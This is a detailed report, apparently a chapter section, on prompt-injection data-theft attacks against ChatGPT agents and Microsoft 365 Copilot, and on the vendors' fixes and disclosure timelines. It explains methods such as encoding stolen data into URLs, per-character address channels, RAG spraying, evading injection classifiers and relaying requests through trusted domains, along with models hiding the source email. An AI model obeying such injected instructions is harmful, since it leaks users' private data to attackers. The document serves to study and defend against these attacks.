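OpenAI explained its new approach on January 28, 2026, in a blog post and a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Under the new rule, ChatGPT may load an address automatically if that exact address was already public. OpenAI checks this by looking up the address in an index built by a crawler, a program that finds public web pages by following links. The crawler has no access to conversations or accounts. If it did, an address containing a user's secret could enter the index through the leak itself and then count as public.

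As Rehberger understands it, once a user types an address in a message, ChatGPT also allows that address for the rest of the chat. If an address is neither public nor supplied by the user, ChatGPT either looks for another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation and lets them decide whether to open it.

In Dana's case, the model wrote the image address ending in her meeting code, TULIP-7, while answering her. The crawler should never have encountered that address before, so ChatGPT would not load the image. This defense works even if the hidden text completely controls what the model writes.

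A list of trusted domains is weaker than the exact-address rule because the owner of a domain doesn't control everything that happens on it. OpenAI gives redirects as one reason for rejecting such lists, and Tenable's bing.com links are a good example. Rehberger's storage account on windows.net didn't need a redirect. Under the exact-address rule, an attacker can still own a page on a trusted domain, but can't have the model add Dana's code to the end of that page's address or to a redirect link already in the index.

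OpenAI's other reason is that a strict list would produce frequent false alarms, because people visit far more sites than a short list could cover. People who see many warnings learn to click through them.

The new rule also blocks harmless images. In the forum thread *Did something change?*, developers reported that images returned by their services had stopped appearing in custom GPTs. One dated the change to December 13, 2025, and said that users now had to confirm every outgoing link. The thread started with a public image address that worked when a user pasted it but not when a service returned it. A developer checked the server's logs and found that OpenAI had not visited the address before rejecting it. This fits the published rule, since OpenAI checks whether its crawler has already recorded an address, and it would not have recorded a newly generated one. The developers had found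 no documentation of the change, and one complained that OpenAI seemed to be abandoning independent developers.

### How much can still leak

The rule prevents the model from writing new addresses, but the model can still reveal information by which permitted address it chooses. If there are *N* permitted addresses and the attacker can see requests to all of them, one request can distinguish at most *N* messages. It can therefore reveal at most log₂ *N* bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 36 addresses, the limit is about 5.2 bits, enough to identify one letter or digit. A series of *k* requests can reveal up to *k* log₂ *N* bits.

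Dana's code has six characters without the hyphen. If each could be any letter or digit, there are 36⁶ possible codes, or about 2.2 billion, and identifying one takes just over 31 bits.

| Permitted addresses | Most bits per request | Fewest requests for a six-character code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 32 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 6 |
| 1,296 | 10.3 | 3 |
| 46,656 | 15.5 | 2 |

Doubling the number of addresses adds only one bit per request, so stealing a long document is slow. But this limit gives little protection to a short password and none to a fact with two possible values, such as whether a company has decided to accept an offer.

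Rehberger, who described the method in 2023, says OpenAI's paper acknowledges that an attacker can steal data by using a separate web address for each character. The addresses must now be in OpenAI's index, but Rehberger notes that a fairly large blog probably already has 36 indexed pages. An attacker with thousands of pages could use each one to represent a longer piece of text.

Attackers face practical obstacles because browsers may not request the same address twice and requests can arrive in the wrong order. Rehberger suggested that OpenAI could make theft harder by storing each response for a few minutes or by stopping the agent from visiting an address more than once in a session. This would help protect long texts, but a ban on repeat visits would not protect TULIP-7, which has no repeated characters. If the six requests arrived in a random order, the attacker would have only 720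 arrangements to try.

A similar attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in 2026. Willison (2026) described a website that invited Claude to browse user profiles alphabetically, with a link for each letter. By following the links, Claude revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself and paid no bounty. It then stopped Claude's web-fetching tool from following links found in the pages it fetched. The case shows that a model can be persuaded to spell out personal details, but not how well OpenAI's index would have worked.

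OpenAI promises only to prevent the agent from quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself. It does not guarantee that a page's content is true or free of harmful instructions, or that a site won't deceive the user. Rehberger called the new rule a significant improvement but doubted that every OpenAI developer would know to use it. He had seen this problem before, when the macOS and iOS apps lacked url_safe.

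In March 2026 OpenAI said that it applied the mechanism, by then called Safe Url, to navigation and bookmarks in its Atlas browser and to searches and navigation in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for longer investigations. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that, in most of the cases the company knew about, attempts to steal information from a conversation fail before reaching this mechanism because safety training leads the agent to refuse. OpenAI gave no figures to support this.

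*The Framing Gap* (2026), an outside study, tested whether hostile content could make models leak a confidential value. The model leaked in up to 100 percent of trials through OpenAI's API, the interface for developers, but in none of 48 valid trials in ChatGPT itself. With so few trials, the true rate in ChatGPT could still be as high as about 6 percent. The researchers could not see inside the product and did not say which defense was responsible, so the result is weak evidence that Safe Url in particular prevented the leaks.

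OpenAI has since added a stricter option called Lockdown Mode, which began to reach personal accounts in June 2026. It limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. According to an *OpenAI Help* page quoted by Willison (2026), the mode doesn't stop injections from appearing in what ChatGPT reads, and they can still make its answers wrong.

### The API log viewer

While OpenAI was tightening its rule for loading images in ChatGPT, its log viewer for developers was still loading images without that rule. Developers who build their own assistants on OpenAI's models can use the viewer, which is on OpenAI's website, to read past conversations. In November 2025 the security company PromptArmor reported that the viewer displayed Markdown images from any server.

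PromptArmor built a mock tool for checking the identity of bank customers. The tool combined customers' personal data with material from the internet in which an attacker had hidden an injection. The injection made the model write an image address containing a customer's data. The tool's filter blocked the answer as malicious, so the tool's user never saw the image. But the filter also flagged the conversation for review. When a developer opened the conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, the viewer loaded the image and sent the data to the attacker.

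A developer who blocked every outside image could therefore still lose data by investigating an attack. PromptArmor found the same weakness in several of OpenAI's preview and test pages, and in a starter app that OpenAI gives developers.

According to PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs*, PromptArmor submitted its report to OpenAI through Bugcrowd on November 17, sent steps for reproducing the attack three days later, and answered questions on November 24, 25 and 26. The report was closed as "Not Applicable" on December 4, and PromptArmor then published its findings. OpenAI responded that it had not seen the report because Bugcrowd had triaged it. OpenAI confirmed the flaw and reopened the report on January 22, 2026, saying that a fix was under way. PromptArmor's account does not give a completion date for the fix.

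PromptArmor was fairly forgiving, writing that prompt injections are hard to triage because they often don't fit the existing categories of vulnerability. This is less true of PromptArmor's report than of many others, because OpenAI had been working on the same problem in ChatGPT for two years and one of its engineers would probably have recognized it. OpenAI's explanation suggests that the report was closed because of a screening mistake, not because OpenAI judged the behavior acceptable. But OpenAI had chosen to have Bugcrowd screen its reports, and PromptArmor couldn't tell that nobody at OpenAI had read this one.

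### ChatGPhish

On April 29, 2026, the security company Permiso reported a flaw that it later named ChatGPhish. The attack begins when someone uses a Firefox menu to have ChatGPT summarize a web page. Hidden instructions on the page make ChatGPT add a fake security alert below a genuine summary. The alert can contain a link or a QR code. Permiso's researchers demonstrated the attack on a page of the code-hosting site GitHub and on an ordinary website of their own.

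The attack in Permiso's first report, whose title included "Data Exfiltration", leaked much less than the earlier ones. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* lists the leaked data as the user's IP address, browser details, the time ChatGPT produced the answer and, in some cases, the referring page. Together these could confirm that a particular person had read a particular page. The image addresses were fixed, so they carried nothing from the conversation. The more serious danger is that a user might trust the fake alert because it appears in ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI's rule about addresses was not meant to prevent that kind of deception.

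It is less clear why ChatGPT loaded the images. Permiso says that Firefox passes the page's content into ChatGPT. If that content arrives as part of the user's message, ChatGPT may treat the addresses in it as ones the user supplied. The same problem arose with Samoilenko's copied text in 2023. Permiso does not test this explanation, and the crawler might instead have seen the addresses before.

Permiso's report received three different labels in three days. On April 30 it was marked "Not Reproducible" because it lacked detail. On May 1 Permiso sent a revised version with screenshots and more detailed steps. That version was first classified as "Not Applicable" and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso asked for further discussion of the phishing risk on May 7 and published its findings on May 29. Permiso attributes the first reply to OpenAI, but the reports went through Bugcrowd,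 so Bugcrowd's staff may have made some or all of these decisions.

The first label may have been fair, since Permiso added detail afterward. The last one leaves OpenAI's position unclear because Permiso's timeline doesn't give the status of the original report. OpenAI may have been preparing a fix or may have decided against one. Expert Insights asked OpenAI for comment for *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026) but had received no reply when it published the article on June 1.

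## How did OpenAI respond to zero-click attacks on ChatGPT's connected accounts?

In the image attacks, the user's browser or app sent the stolen data. In 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT users connect their mail and files to an agent that opens web pages itself. The agent runs on OpenAI's servers, so hidden text could now make those servers send the data. Where the dates are known, OpenAI fixed the flaws described below much faster than it had fixed the image leaks. But it didn't always tell the people who found the flaws that it had fixed them, and a researcher got around one early fix within weeks.

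### Why nobody outside OpenAI sees the leak

Suppose Dana connects her mailbox to Deep Research and asks for a report on her recent mail. The agent reads the stranger's newsletter, follows the hidden text and opens a web page whose address ends in TULIP-7. The request goes from OpenAI's data center to the stranger's server. Dana's browser exchanges data only with OpenAI, and no broken picture appears in the answer.

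The user's employer can't see the theft either. Radware points out that web gateways, monitoring software on staff computers and browser policies all miss a request that starts inside OpenAI's infrastructure. Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in stressing the limits of older tools, but it is right about where the traffic goes.

OpenAI can block a server-side leak for every user at once, whereas it had to add the url_safe check for images to each of its apps separately. It is also the only party that can look for past thefts. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Radware's researchers had no evidence of anyone exploiting the first flaw they found, but this is weak reassurance because the researchers could not have seen such an attack.

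### ShadowLeak

Radware's first attack, ShadowLeak, used an email that looked like a routine message about a company restructuring. The email contained hidden instructions for Deep Research to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox and open a URL containing them.

The agent refused the first, blunt versions of the attack. It searched online for addresses it classed as suspicious instead of opening them. These safeguards were inconsistent, and some requests got through when the agent was told to keep trying, though often without the stolen data. The attack became reliable once the hidden text also told the agent to encode the personal details first, so the software that opened pages received only a harmless-looking string. Radware reports success in 100 percent of repeated tests but doesn't say how many it ran.

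Every obstacle Radware describes could stop an attack only some of the time. By then, OpenAI already knew that a web address could carry stolen data and had been checking image addresses for 18 months, but Radware observed no comparable restriction on the addresses that Deep Research could open directly.

Radware reported the flaw through Bugcrowd on June 18, 2025. Bugcrowd passed the report to OpenAI the next day, and Radware added a more reliable version of the attack. According to Radware's timeline, OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged the vulnerability and marked it as resolved on September 3. Insurance Journal, citing what OpenAI told Radware, dates the fix to September 3. The most likely explanation for the different dates is that OpenAI closed the report about a month after the attack stopped working. Radware's write-up mentions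 no bounty or CVE.

### AgentFlayer

Like ShadowLeak, AgentFlayer stole data from connected accounts in the summer of 2025, but it sent the data out through the victim's browser. Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the security company Zenity presented the attack at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas, according to Cyber Security News' *ChatGPT "0-Click" Connectors Vulnerability*.

The victim uploads a document to ChatGPT and asks for a summary. The document contains hidden instructions for ChatGPT to search the victim's Google Drive for API keys and put them in an image address. "Zero-click" is a slight exaggeration, because the victim has to upload the attacker's file, though people do upload files from strangers.

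The first attempt failed because url_safe rejected the address of the researchers' test server. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* explains that the researchers then used an address on Microsoft's file storage service, which url_safe still trusted. Rehberger had reported this weakness to OpenAI in October 2024, about ten months before the Black Hat talk. Connectors had since made it more dangerous, because it now exposed files the victim had never put into a chat.

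OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025), a machine-written entry in an AI incident database, records that OpenAI mitigated the problem after disclosure. This is consistent with Rehberger's observation that OpenAI strengthened url_safe around August. Zenity Labs mentions no bounty or CVE and does not say when it reported the problem, so OpenAI's response time in this case is unknown.

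### ZombieAgent

OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak stopped the agent from adding anything to a web address it had been given, so it could no longer attach Dana's code to the end of the stranger's address. But the agent could still open complete addresses and choose which ones to open.

Zvika Babo of Radware used that gap in ZombieAgent. The attacker's email supplied a set of complete web addresses, each standing for one character, and the agent spelled out the stolen text by opening them in order. Rehberger had tried the same idea against url_safe in 2023. OpenAI had therefore known for almost two years that blocking altered addresses would not be enough, although ZombieAgent ran on OpenAI's servers rather than in a browser.

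*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that the attack sent data directly from ChatGPT's servers, as ShadowLeak did, and planted entries in the victim's long-term memory. In the zero-click version, the user only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with Gmail. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* also describes a one-click version and lists Outlook, GitHub, Teams and Jira among the services ChatGPT could connect to.

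Babo reported ZombieAgent through Bugcrowd in September 2025, the same month OpenAI marked ShadowLeak as resolved. OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent in mid-December, and Radware published its findings on January 8, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

The December fix was probably the exact-address rule that OpenAI explained publicly in January. A developer had dated the new image restrictions to December 13, which is about when the fix was made. The rule would block new addresses prepared for an attack, but not addresses already in OpenAI's index. If this was the fix, the three months are easier to defend, because OpenAI replaced a patch for one attack with a rule that covered both images and agents.

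### A leak through the code environment

ChatGPT can also run code in a container, a sealed-off environment on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI restricted the container's direct access to the internet, but Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how data could still leave through DNS, the system that finds the numerical address for a name such as example.com. The container could still make DNS lookups, and a lookup can carry data inside the name.

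An attacker had to get the victim to paste in a malicious prompt or use a custom GPT that the attacker had built. The attack could then send the victim's messages and uploaded files out of ChatGPT without any sign in the chat. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem internally and fully deployed a fix on February 20, 2026, according to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026).

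An outside researcher may have found the flaw much earlier. Aizen (2025), in *RCE & DNS Exfiltration in ChatGPT Canvas*, described sending data out of ChatGPT's code environment through DNS in tests from December 2024 and January 2025. Aizen lists the report's status as "dismissed". This is one person's account, and the route Aizen used may have differed in detail from the one OpenAI fixed a year later. If they were the same, OpenAI dismissed a report of a flaw that it later presented as its own discovery.

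### The shared package server

On September 8, 2026, Check Point published another flaw, which let one ChatGPT account take data from another. OpenAI kept its containers off the open internet by having them fetch software packages from an internal server, but containers belonging to different customers shared that server. Any container could attach text to an item on the server, and any other container could read that text. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes Check Point's description of the result as a "shared clipboard".

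The attacker left a task on the server. The victim's ChatGPT session then needed an instruction to look there, which could arrive in a pasted prompt, a shared conversation or a custom GPT, according to ThreatCluster's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Enables Gmail Data Theft via Hidden Channel* (2026). In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT answered the victim's question normally, and in the same turn fetched email data from the connected Gmail account and left it on the server for the attacker. Medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that the only clue was a label beside the answer, which appeared after ChatGPT had read the data.

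The attack depended on both prompt injection and a failure to isolate customers from each other. The injection made ChatGPT use the victim's Gmail access for the attacker, and the shared server carried the attacker's instructions in and the data out. The server would have been a security flaw even in a product without a language model, because two customers' containers should not be able to exchange messages.

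OpenAI confirmed to Check Point that it had taken the server out of service, which closed the route whether or not ChatGPT would still obey such a message. ThreatCluster lists no CVE, which is consistent with OpenAI's policy on flaws in its own servers.

Check Point's report may not have prompted OpenAI to shut down the server. Neither TechRadar nor medianet says when Check Point reported the flaw or when OpenAI retired the server. Check Point also told medianet that the same internal service played a part in a later compromise of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and that Check Point had demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to it. OpenAI therefore had a second strong reason to remove the server. The public record doesn't show how severe OpenAI considered Check Point's report on its own.

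### Faster fixes in 2026

OpenAI moved fastest when it could remove one faulty component. On June 4, 2026, Zenity reported AgentForger, an attack in which one click on a link created an autonomous agent with an employee's identity and access. OpenAI acknowledged the report within a day and resolved it within four days by removing the part of the link that made the attack possible. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* praises OpenAI's security team for its speed.

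Two more flaws involved HTML Preview, a feature that runs small web pages inside ChatGPT. Check Point found that a popup could escape the preview's restrictions and send out chats even in Lockdown Mode, a setting meant to limit outgoing requests. In the desktop app, an ordinary conversation was enough to trigger the leak. *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18 and that Check Point retested it. The Hacker News covered the flaw in November in *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

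The other was a conventional web flaw that did not require the model to follow any hidden instruction. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how researchers at Parameter made a shared ChatGPT conversation run their code in the account of any signed-in user who opened it. The code could read private chats and act as the user. Parameter reported the flaw on October 18. OpenAI confirmed it and raised its severity rating three days later, then finished fixing it on October 26, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026).

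The table covers the cases with known dates for both the report and the fix, and adds the original image leak for comparison.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images in ChatGPT | April 2023 | Partly in December 2023, more fully around August 2025 | 8 months, then 28 months in all |
| ShadowLeak | June 18, 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 7 weeks |
| ZombieAgent | September 2025 | Mid-December 2025 | About 3 months |
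| AgentForger | June 4, 2026 | By June 8, 2026 | 4 days |
| Shared-conversation takeover | October 18, 2026 | October 26, 2026 | 8 days |

OpenAI took weeks or months to fix the two flaws in which an agent chose to open an attacker's web address, and days to fix the two that it could trace to a link parameter or a piece of web code. The type of flaw seems a good explanation for the difference, because few people would miss a link parameter if OpenAI removed it, but an agent that can't open web pages is not much use for research. However, the two quick fixes are also the most recent, so OpenAI may have become faster at handling all reports, and four cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

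OpenAI also became somewhat more communicative. Tenable spent two months in early 2025 asking for updates on its url_safe report, and Radware learned of the ShadowLeak fix weeks after it was made, but OpenAI answered Zenity within a day in 2026. Nearly all of these dates come from the people who found the flaws, and they tend to publish a timeline when they have a complaint or a success to report.

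The known rewards were small. Parameter received $5,000 for a flaw that OpenAI classified as P1, the top priority on Bugcrowd's scale. In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, Willison (2026) called the payment a bit cheap for such a serious flaw. OpenAI raised its security rewards shortly afterward, in November.

Adam Uzonyi received $2,000 for another P1 report, which described ChatGPT revealing other users' personal and health information. OpenAI's program accepted the report only after reopening it. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) blames a triage failure and describes a problem specific to language models, the "Hallucination–Breach Ambiguity Problem". When ChatGPT prints what looks like a stranger's medical record, the record may be real or invented by the model. A researcher usually can't tell which, and neither can an outside triage team without access to OpenAI's data.

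## How did Microsoft handle EchoLeak?

EchoLeak was an attack in which a single email from a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data. The startup Aim Security reported it in January 2025. Microsoft accepted the report, fixed the flaw on its own servers and published a CVE rated critical.

Microsoft had anticipated this kind of attack. Its 2024 post *How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails* described a malicious email that makes an assistant search the user's mail for subjects such as "Password Reset" and leak the results by fetching an image. Copilot had several defenses against such theft, but Aim found a way past each one.

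### Four obstacles

The first defense was a classifier, a program trained to recognize injected instructions before they reach the model. Aim got past it by writing the email as if its instructions were meant for the employee who received it. As Ravia explains, the email never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot. The instructions didn't need to be hidden, for example in white text. Ordinary work email is full of instructions to the recipient, so a classifier that blocked all of them would block much of a company's mail. Ravia also blames a shortage of good training examples, and considers detection inherently difficult but not impossible. Microsoft calls reliable detection an open research problem.

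Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers, so that an employee couldn't click on one that carried company data. But a Markdown link can have its address right beside its text or elsewhere in the document under a label, and Microsoft's filter caught only the first form. Aim could therefore build an attack that needed only one click. The filter had the same gap for images, which load without a click.

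Willison gave Microsoft some credit for the filter but thought the company had forgotten the less common notation. This was an ordinary programming mistake. If Microsoft had checked the addresses after converting the Markdown into a web page, both forms would have looked the same.

The third defense was a Content-Security-Policy, the browser's list of approved image servers. It blocked requests to Aim's own server. However, the list had about 30 distinct entries, and some of them covered every address under a large domain, including all of SharePoint and much of Teams. A list that long is much harder to check for weak points than a short one. When Microsoft fixed a similar leak in Bing Chat in 2023, the new policy allowed images from only four Bing addresses, according to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*.

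Aim then searched the approved domains for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. It found one in SharePoint, but the victim first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service needed no invitation. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* explains that Teams uses this service to fetch pictures for link previews. Dana's browser would request a picture from Teams, and Teams would request it from the stranger's server using an address that ended in TULIP-7. The browser would contact only Microsoft, so it would not break the rule.

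This weakness was public by November 2023, when *Hacking Google Bard* (Willison, 2023) described how Johann Rehberger had stolen data from Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. Google allowed images only from its own domain, but one of its services lets customers run small programs on that domain, and Rehberger used one to record the data.

Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, said Microsoft's defenses failed because AI is unpredictable and offers so many ways in. That explains why the classifier failed, but engineers could have found the other two flaws without studying the model. The filter was incomplete, and the list of trusted servers included one that could fetch outside addresses.

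Aim also hid the source of the attack. Copilot normally refers to the messages it uses, so Aim instructed the email's "recipient" never to mention the email, giving compliance as the reason. Reddy and Gujral write that the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

### How a long email improved the odds

The attack worked only if Copilot read the email. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), meaning it searches the user's mail, files and chats for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. It would probably not read an email unrelated to the question.

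Many RAG systems convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They convert the question in the same way and fetch the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, it is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where the top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. A value of 1 means that the two point in the same direction.

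A short email has one embedding, so a RAG system retrieves it only for a narrow range of questions. The system usually cuts a long email into chunks, each with its own embedding. Aim's email therefore repeated the same instructions under a series of headings, such as employee onboarding, HR questions and leave of absence. A question about any of these topics could bring up a chunk that contained the attack. Aim calls this "RAG spraying", and says an attacker could also do it by sending many emails.

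Aim had considered a more technical version that altered characters at random, which should change a text's embedding but leave the text readable to the model. In a test with one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". But Aim didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, or even whether Copilot searched by comparing embeddings, so it couldn't tailor the alterations to Copilot.

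The simpler email worked anyway. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, but doesn't say how often. That frequency matters because the attack is a greater threat if it works with almost any question than if it needs a particular one.

### "LLM scope violation"

Aim coined this term for the step in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. The stranger can't open Dana's mailbox but can use the text to tell Copilot what to take from it. Ravia compares this to a program that can't read protected files and gets a more privileged program to read them.

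Ravia argues that a narrower term helps people build better defenses, just as identifying stack overflows as one kind of memory error helped programmers develop a specific protection against them. Willison didn't think the pattern was new or needed its own name, since all prompt injection exploits the same weakness. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes EchoLeak as a combination of an attacker's email, access to company content, a model that follows instructions in retrieved text, and a way to send data out, which is close to Willison's lethal trifecta.

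The term describes something a defender could look for, but legitimate work can look the same. Suppose a customer emails Dana to ask for the current price list, and Dana asks Copilot to draft a reply. Copilot would then use a company file in response to text from outside the company, as Dana intended. A defense would have to determine what Dana had agreed to as well as where each passage came from.

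Aim sells a defense of this kind and says on its EchoLeak web page that it can protect all RAG applications and AI agents, but it gives no test results there. After demonstrating a theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot, Aim inferred that other products might be vulnerable because they share Copilot's basic design. The inference was reasonable, and researchers stole data from ChatGPT's connected accounts that summer. But Aim's attack also depended on a gap in Microsoft's link filter and on a Microsoft relay, so a product with the same design but no open route for data to leave would not have leaked this way.

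Aim's evidence doesn't fully support some of its other statements. It calls the result a complete compromise of Copilot's "data integrity", though the theft mainly affected confidentiality. The attack could take anything in the model's context, which consisted of the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched for the question and a few preloaded details such as names. Dana's code would have leaked only if it was in that context.

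Ravia also says that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim's web page says companies can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches introduced such options, so the setting may have been added with the fix.

### From report to repair

The timeline below combines Reddy and Gujral's chronology, the CVE entry in GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), and Gruss's account to Fortune magazine in Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025).

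| 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| January | Aim built a working attack and reported it to MSRC |
| April | Microsoft attempted a fix and, on April 9, reserved a CVE number |
| May | Microsoft found related problems and deployed a server-side fix |
| June 11 | Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 and Aim published its research |

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, a critical rating that fits its AI bug bar. The US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, and a later section explains the difference.

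Customers did not have to install anything. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reports that Microsoft published the EchoLeak entry only for transparency. Microsoft still added EchoLeak to its monthly list of security fixes, bringing the June total to 68, according to The Hacker News (2025).

Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw, and on June 14 the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Microsoft was better placed to know than outside critics, because stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service, but its statement to Fortune didn't explain how it had checked.

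Gruss said that five months was "on the (very) high side" for a flaw like this. The time was closer to four months if counted to the May fix. Gruss also gave the only detailed explanation for the delay. He said the problem was so new that Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams and teach them about it. Microsoft then found more security issues in May, after its first attempted fix. Aim withheld its research until the fix was complete.

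The attack's novelty only partly explains how long the fix took. Microsoft had published a description of nearly the same attack the year before, and in 2023 it had taken 68 days to fix the image leak in Bing Chat. But what one security team knows doesn't automatically reach another product's engineers. The EchoLeak chain also involved Copilot, SharePoint and Teams, and blocking the relay in Teams would not have fixed the missed links in Copilot. The extra problems found in May suggest that Microsoft was looking for variants, which takes longer than blocking one address.

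The CVE's one-sentence description leaves out what Microsoft changed. Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot began to strip the overlooked link format and embedded images from outside content. In July 2025 Microsoft said that it responds to every report by looking for variants and protecting against the general class of problem, and gave Rehberger's earlier report of an image leak as an example. EchoLeak casts doubt on that claim, because it was a variant of the image leak and still worked in Microsoft's main business assistant. The team that reported EchoLeak later reported further attacks on Copilot, named ReLeak, which the next section covers.

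### Was it the first zero-click attack?

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first known zero-click AI vulnerability. If "zero-click" means that data leaves without the victim clicking on anything, this is wrong. Rehberger's 2023 *Bing Chat* post describes a browser sending data to an attacker "without user interaction". Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugins*, from the same year, describes ChatGPT automatically loading images that send data this way, but doesn't use the term "zero-click". Rehberger used the term for image loading in two later Embrace The Red posts, *Hacking Google Bard* in November 2023 and *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*, which covered Google's NotebookLM more than a year before Aim published.

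On its web page, Aim claims more narrowly that EchoLeak was the first zero-click attack on a widely used generative AI product to have an AI vulnerability at its core, not rely on specific user behavior and not limit what data could be taken. These conditions fairly exclude some earlier attacks. In the ChatGPT case, the user had to send the assistant to the malicious page. The Bing Chat attack could take only the conversation and the contents of the page the user was visiting. SC Media also reported that Salt Labs found a zero-click exploit of ChatGPT plugins in 2023 that exposed private code. Aim's conditions would exclude it if the fault lay only in the plugins' conventional code.

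The Bard attack is harder to exclude. The attacker shared a Google Doc with the victim, and Bard could read the victim's documents. If the victim had to ask about that document, Aim's distinction holds but is narrow. In Aim's own video, the victim asks Copilot about a subject mentioned in the attacker's email, according to SC Media. Goldman writes that Copilot scans email in the background and then follows the instructions, but the attack chain Aim published requires a question from the user.

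EchoLeak's main advance was that the victim could trigger the attack by asking an ordinary work question, without knowing that the hostile email existed. Aim may well have been the first to show this together with an automatic data leak from a major workplace assistant.

The claim that EchoLeak was the first practical attack criminals could use is much weaker. Reddy and Gujral similarly write that people largely considered these attacks theoretical before EchoLeak. But in May 2023, Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, described a working demonstration by Rehberger that took email from Gmail through ChatGPT plugins. Bargury (2024) then presented "Remote Copilot Execution" at the Black Hat conference, describing how to take control of Microsoft's Copilot with a way in, a jailbreak and a way to cause harm. EchoLeak was also a demonstration in the sense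 that nobody is known to have used it against a real victim.

### Which defenses would have stopped it?

Reddy and Gujral, researchers at George Washington University, published the first academic case study of EchoLeak that set out to draw engineering lessons from it. They used only public information and did not reproduce the attack. They map each step of the attack to standard lists of security weaknesses and controls, and recommend several layers of defense. They also call Microsoft's repairs "emergency patches", although Microsoft made them in stages over four months.

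In a table, the study predicts which defenses would stop each part of the attack. These are the predictions for the last part, the automatic leak.

| Defense | Stops the automatic leak? |
| --- | --- |
| Tags that mark outside text as untrusted | No |
| Using only internal sources by default | No |
| Restricting the format of answers | No |
| Monitoring outgoing data | No |
| Allowing or blocking specific web addresses | Yes |
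| A stricter browser rule | Yes |
| A relay that fetches only signed image addresses | Yes |
| Human approval for outside content | Yes |

Reddy and Gujral write in one sentence of their study that the results come from "our tests", but they state elsewhere that they ran no experiments. Their table is therefore an argument about how the defenses should work, and parts of it conflict with the text. In the text, they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. That seems right, because the model would never see the attacker's instructions. But in the table, they write that using internal sources by default would not stop the leak.

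They are also too hopeful that tagging can create a hard separation between trusted and untrusted text. The experiments by Ye and colleagues give reason to doubt this, especially when an email sounds like a routine request from a colleague, as Aim's did.

The predictions about the data's route out are stronger. A browser rule that left the Teams relay off its list of allowed sites would have blocked Aim's final step. A relay that required a signature could also have blocked it, as long as Microsoft's servers did not sign addresses the model had just written. Like OpenAI's later rule for ChatGPT, these defenses don't depend on recognizing the hostile email.

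Human approval can also work, and Microsoft already relies on it in Outlook, where Copilot can draft an email but the user has to send it. For images, Copilot would have to ask Dana to approve each outside picture, which would create the frequent warnings that OpenAI wanted to avoid.

Keeping outside mail away from internal data has a larger drawback, because much of what Dana needs to know about a client is in the client's own messages. Reddy and Gujral would let Copilot use outside content when the user explicitly asks for it. But when Dana asks Copilot to go over her recent mail, her request covers both her colleague's message and the stranger's newsletter, so Microsoft would still have to block the route by which data could leave.

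## What happened to other reports about Microsoft's Copilot?

Researchers told Microsoft about data theft through its assistants both before and after EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed the leaks, though it closed one early report within a day and refused to pay for another. Researchers and Microsoft disagree about whether the company fixed what the attacks had in common or only blocked each route for stealing data as someone found it.

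### Bing Chat

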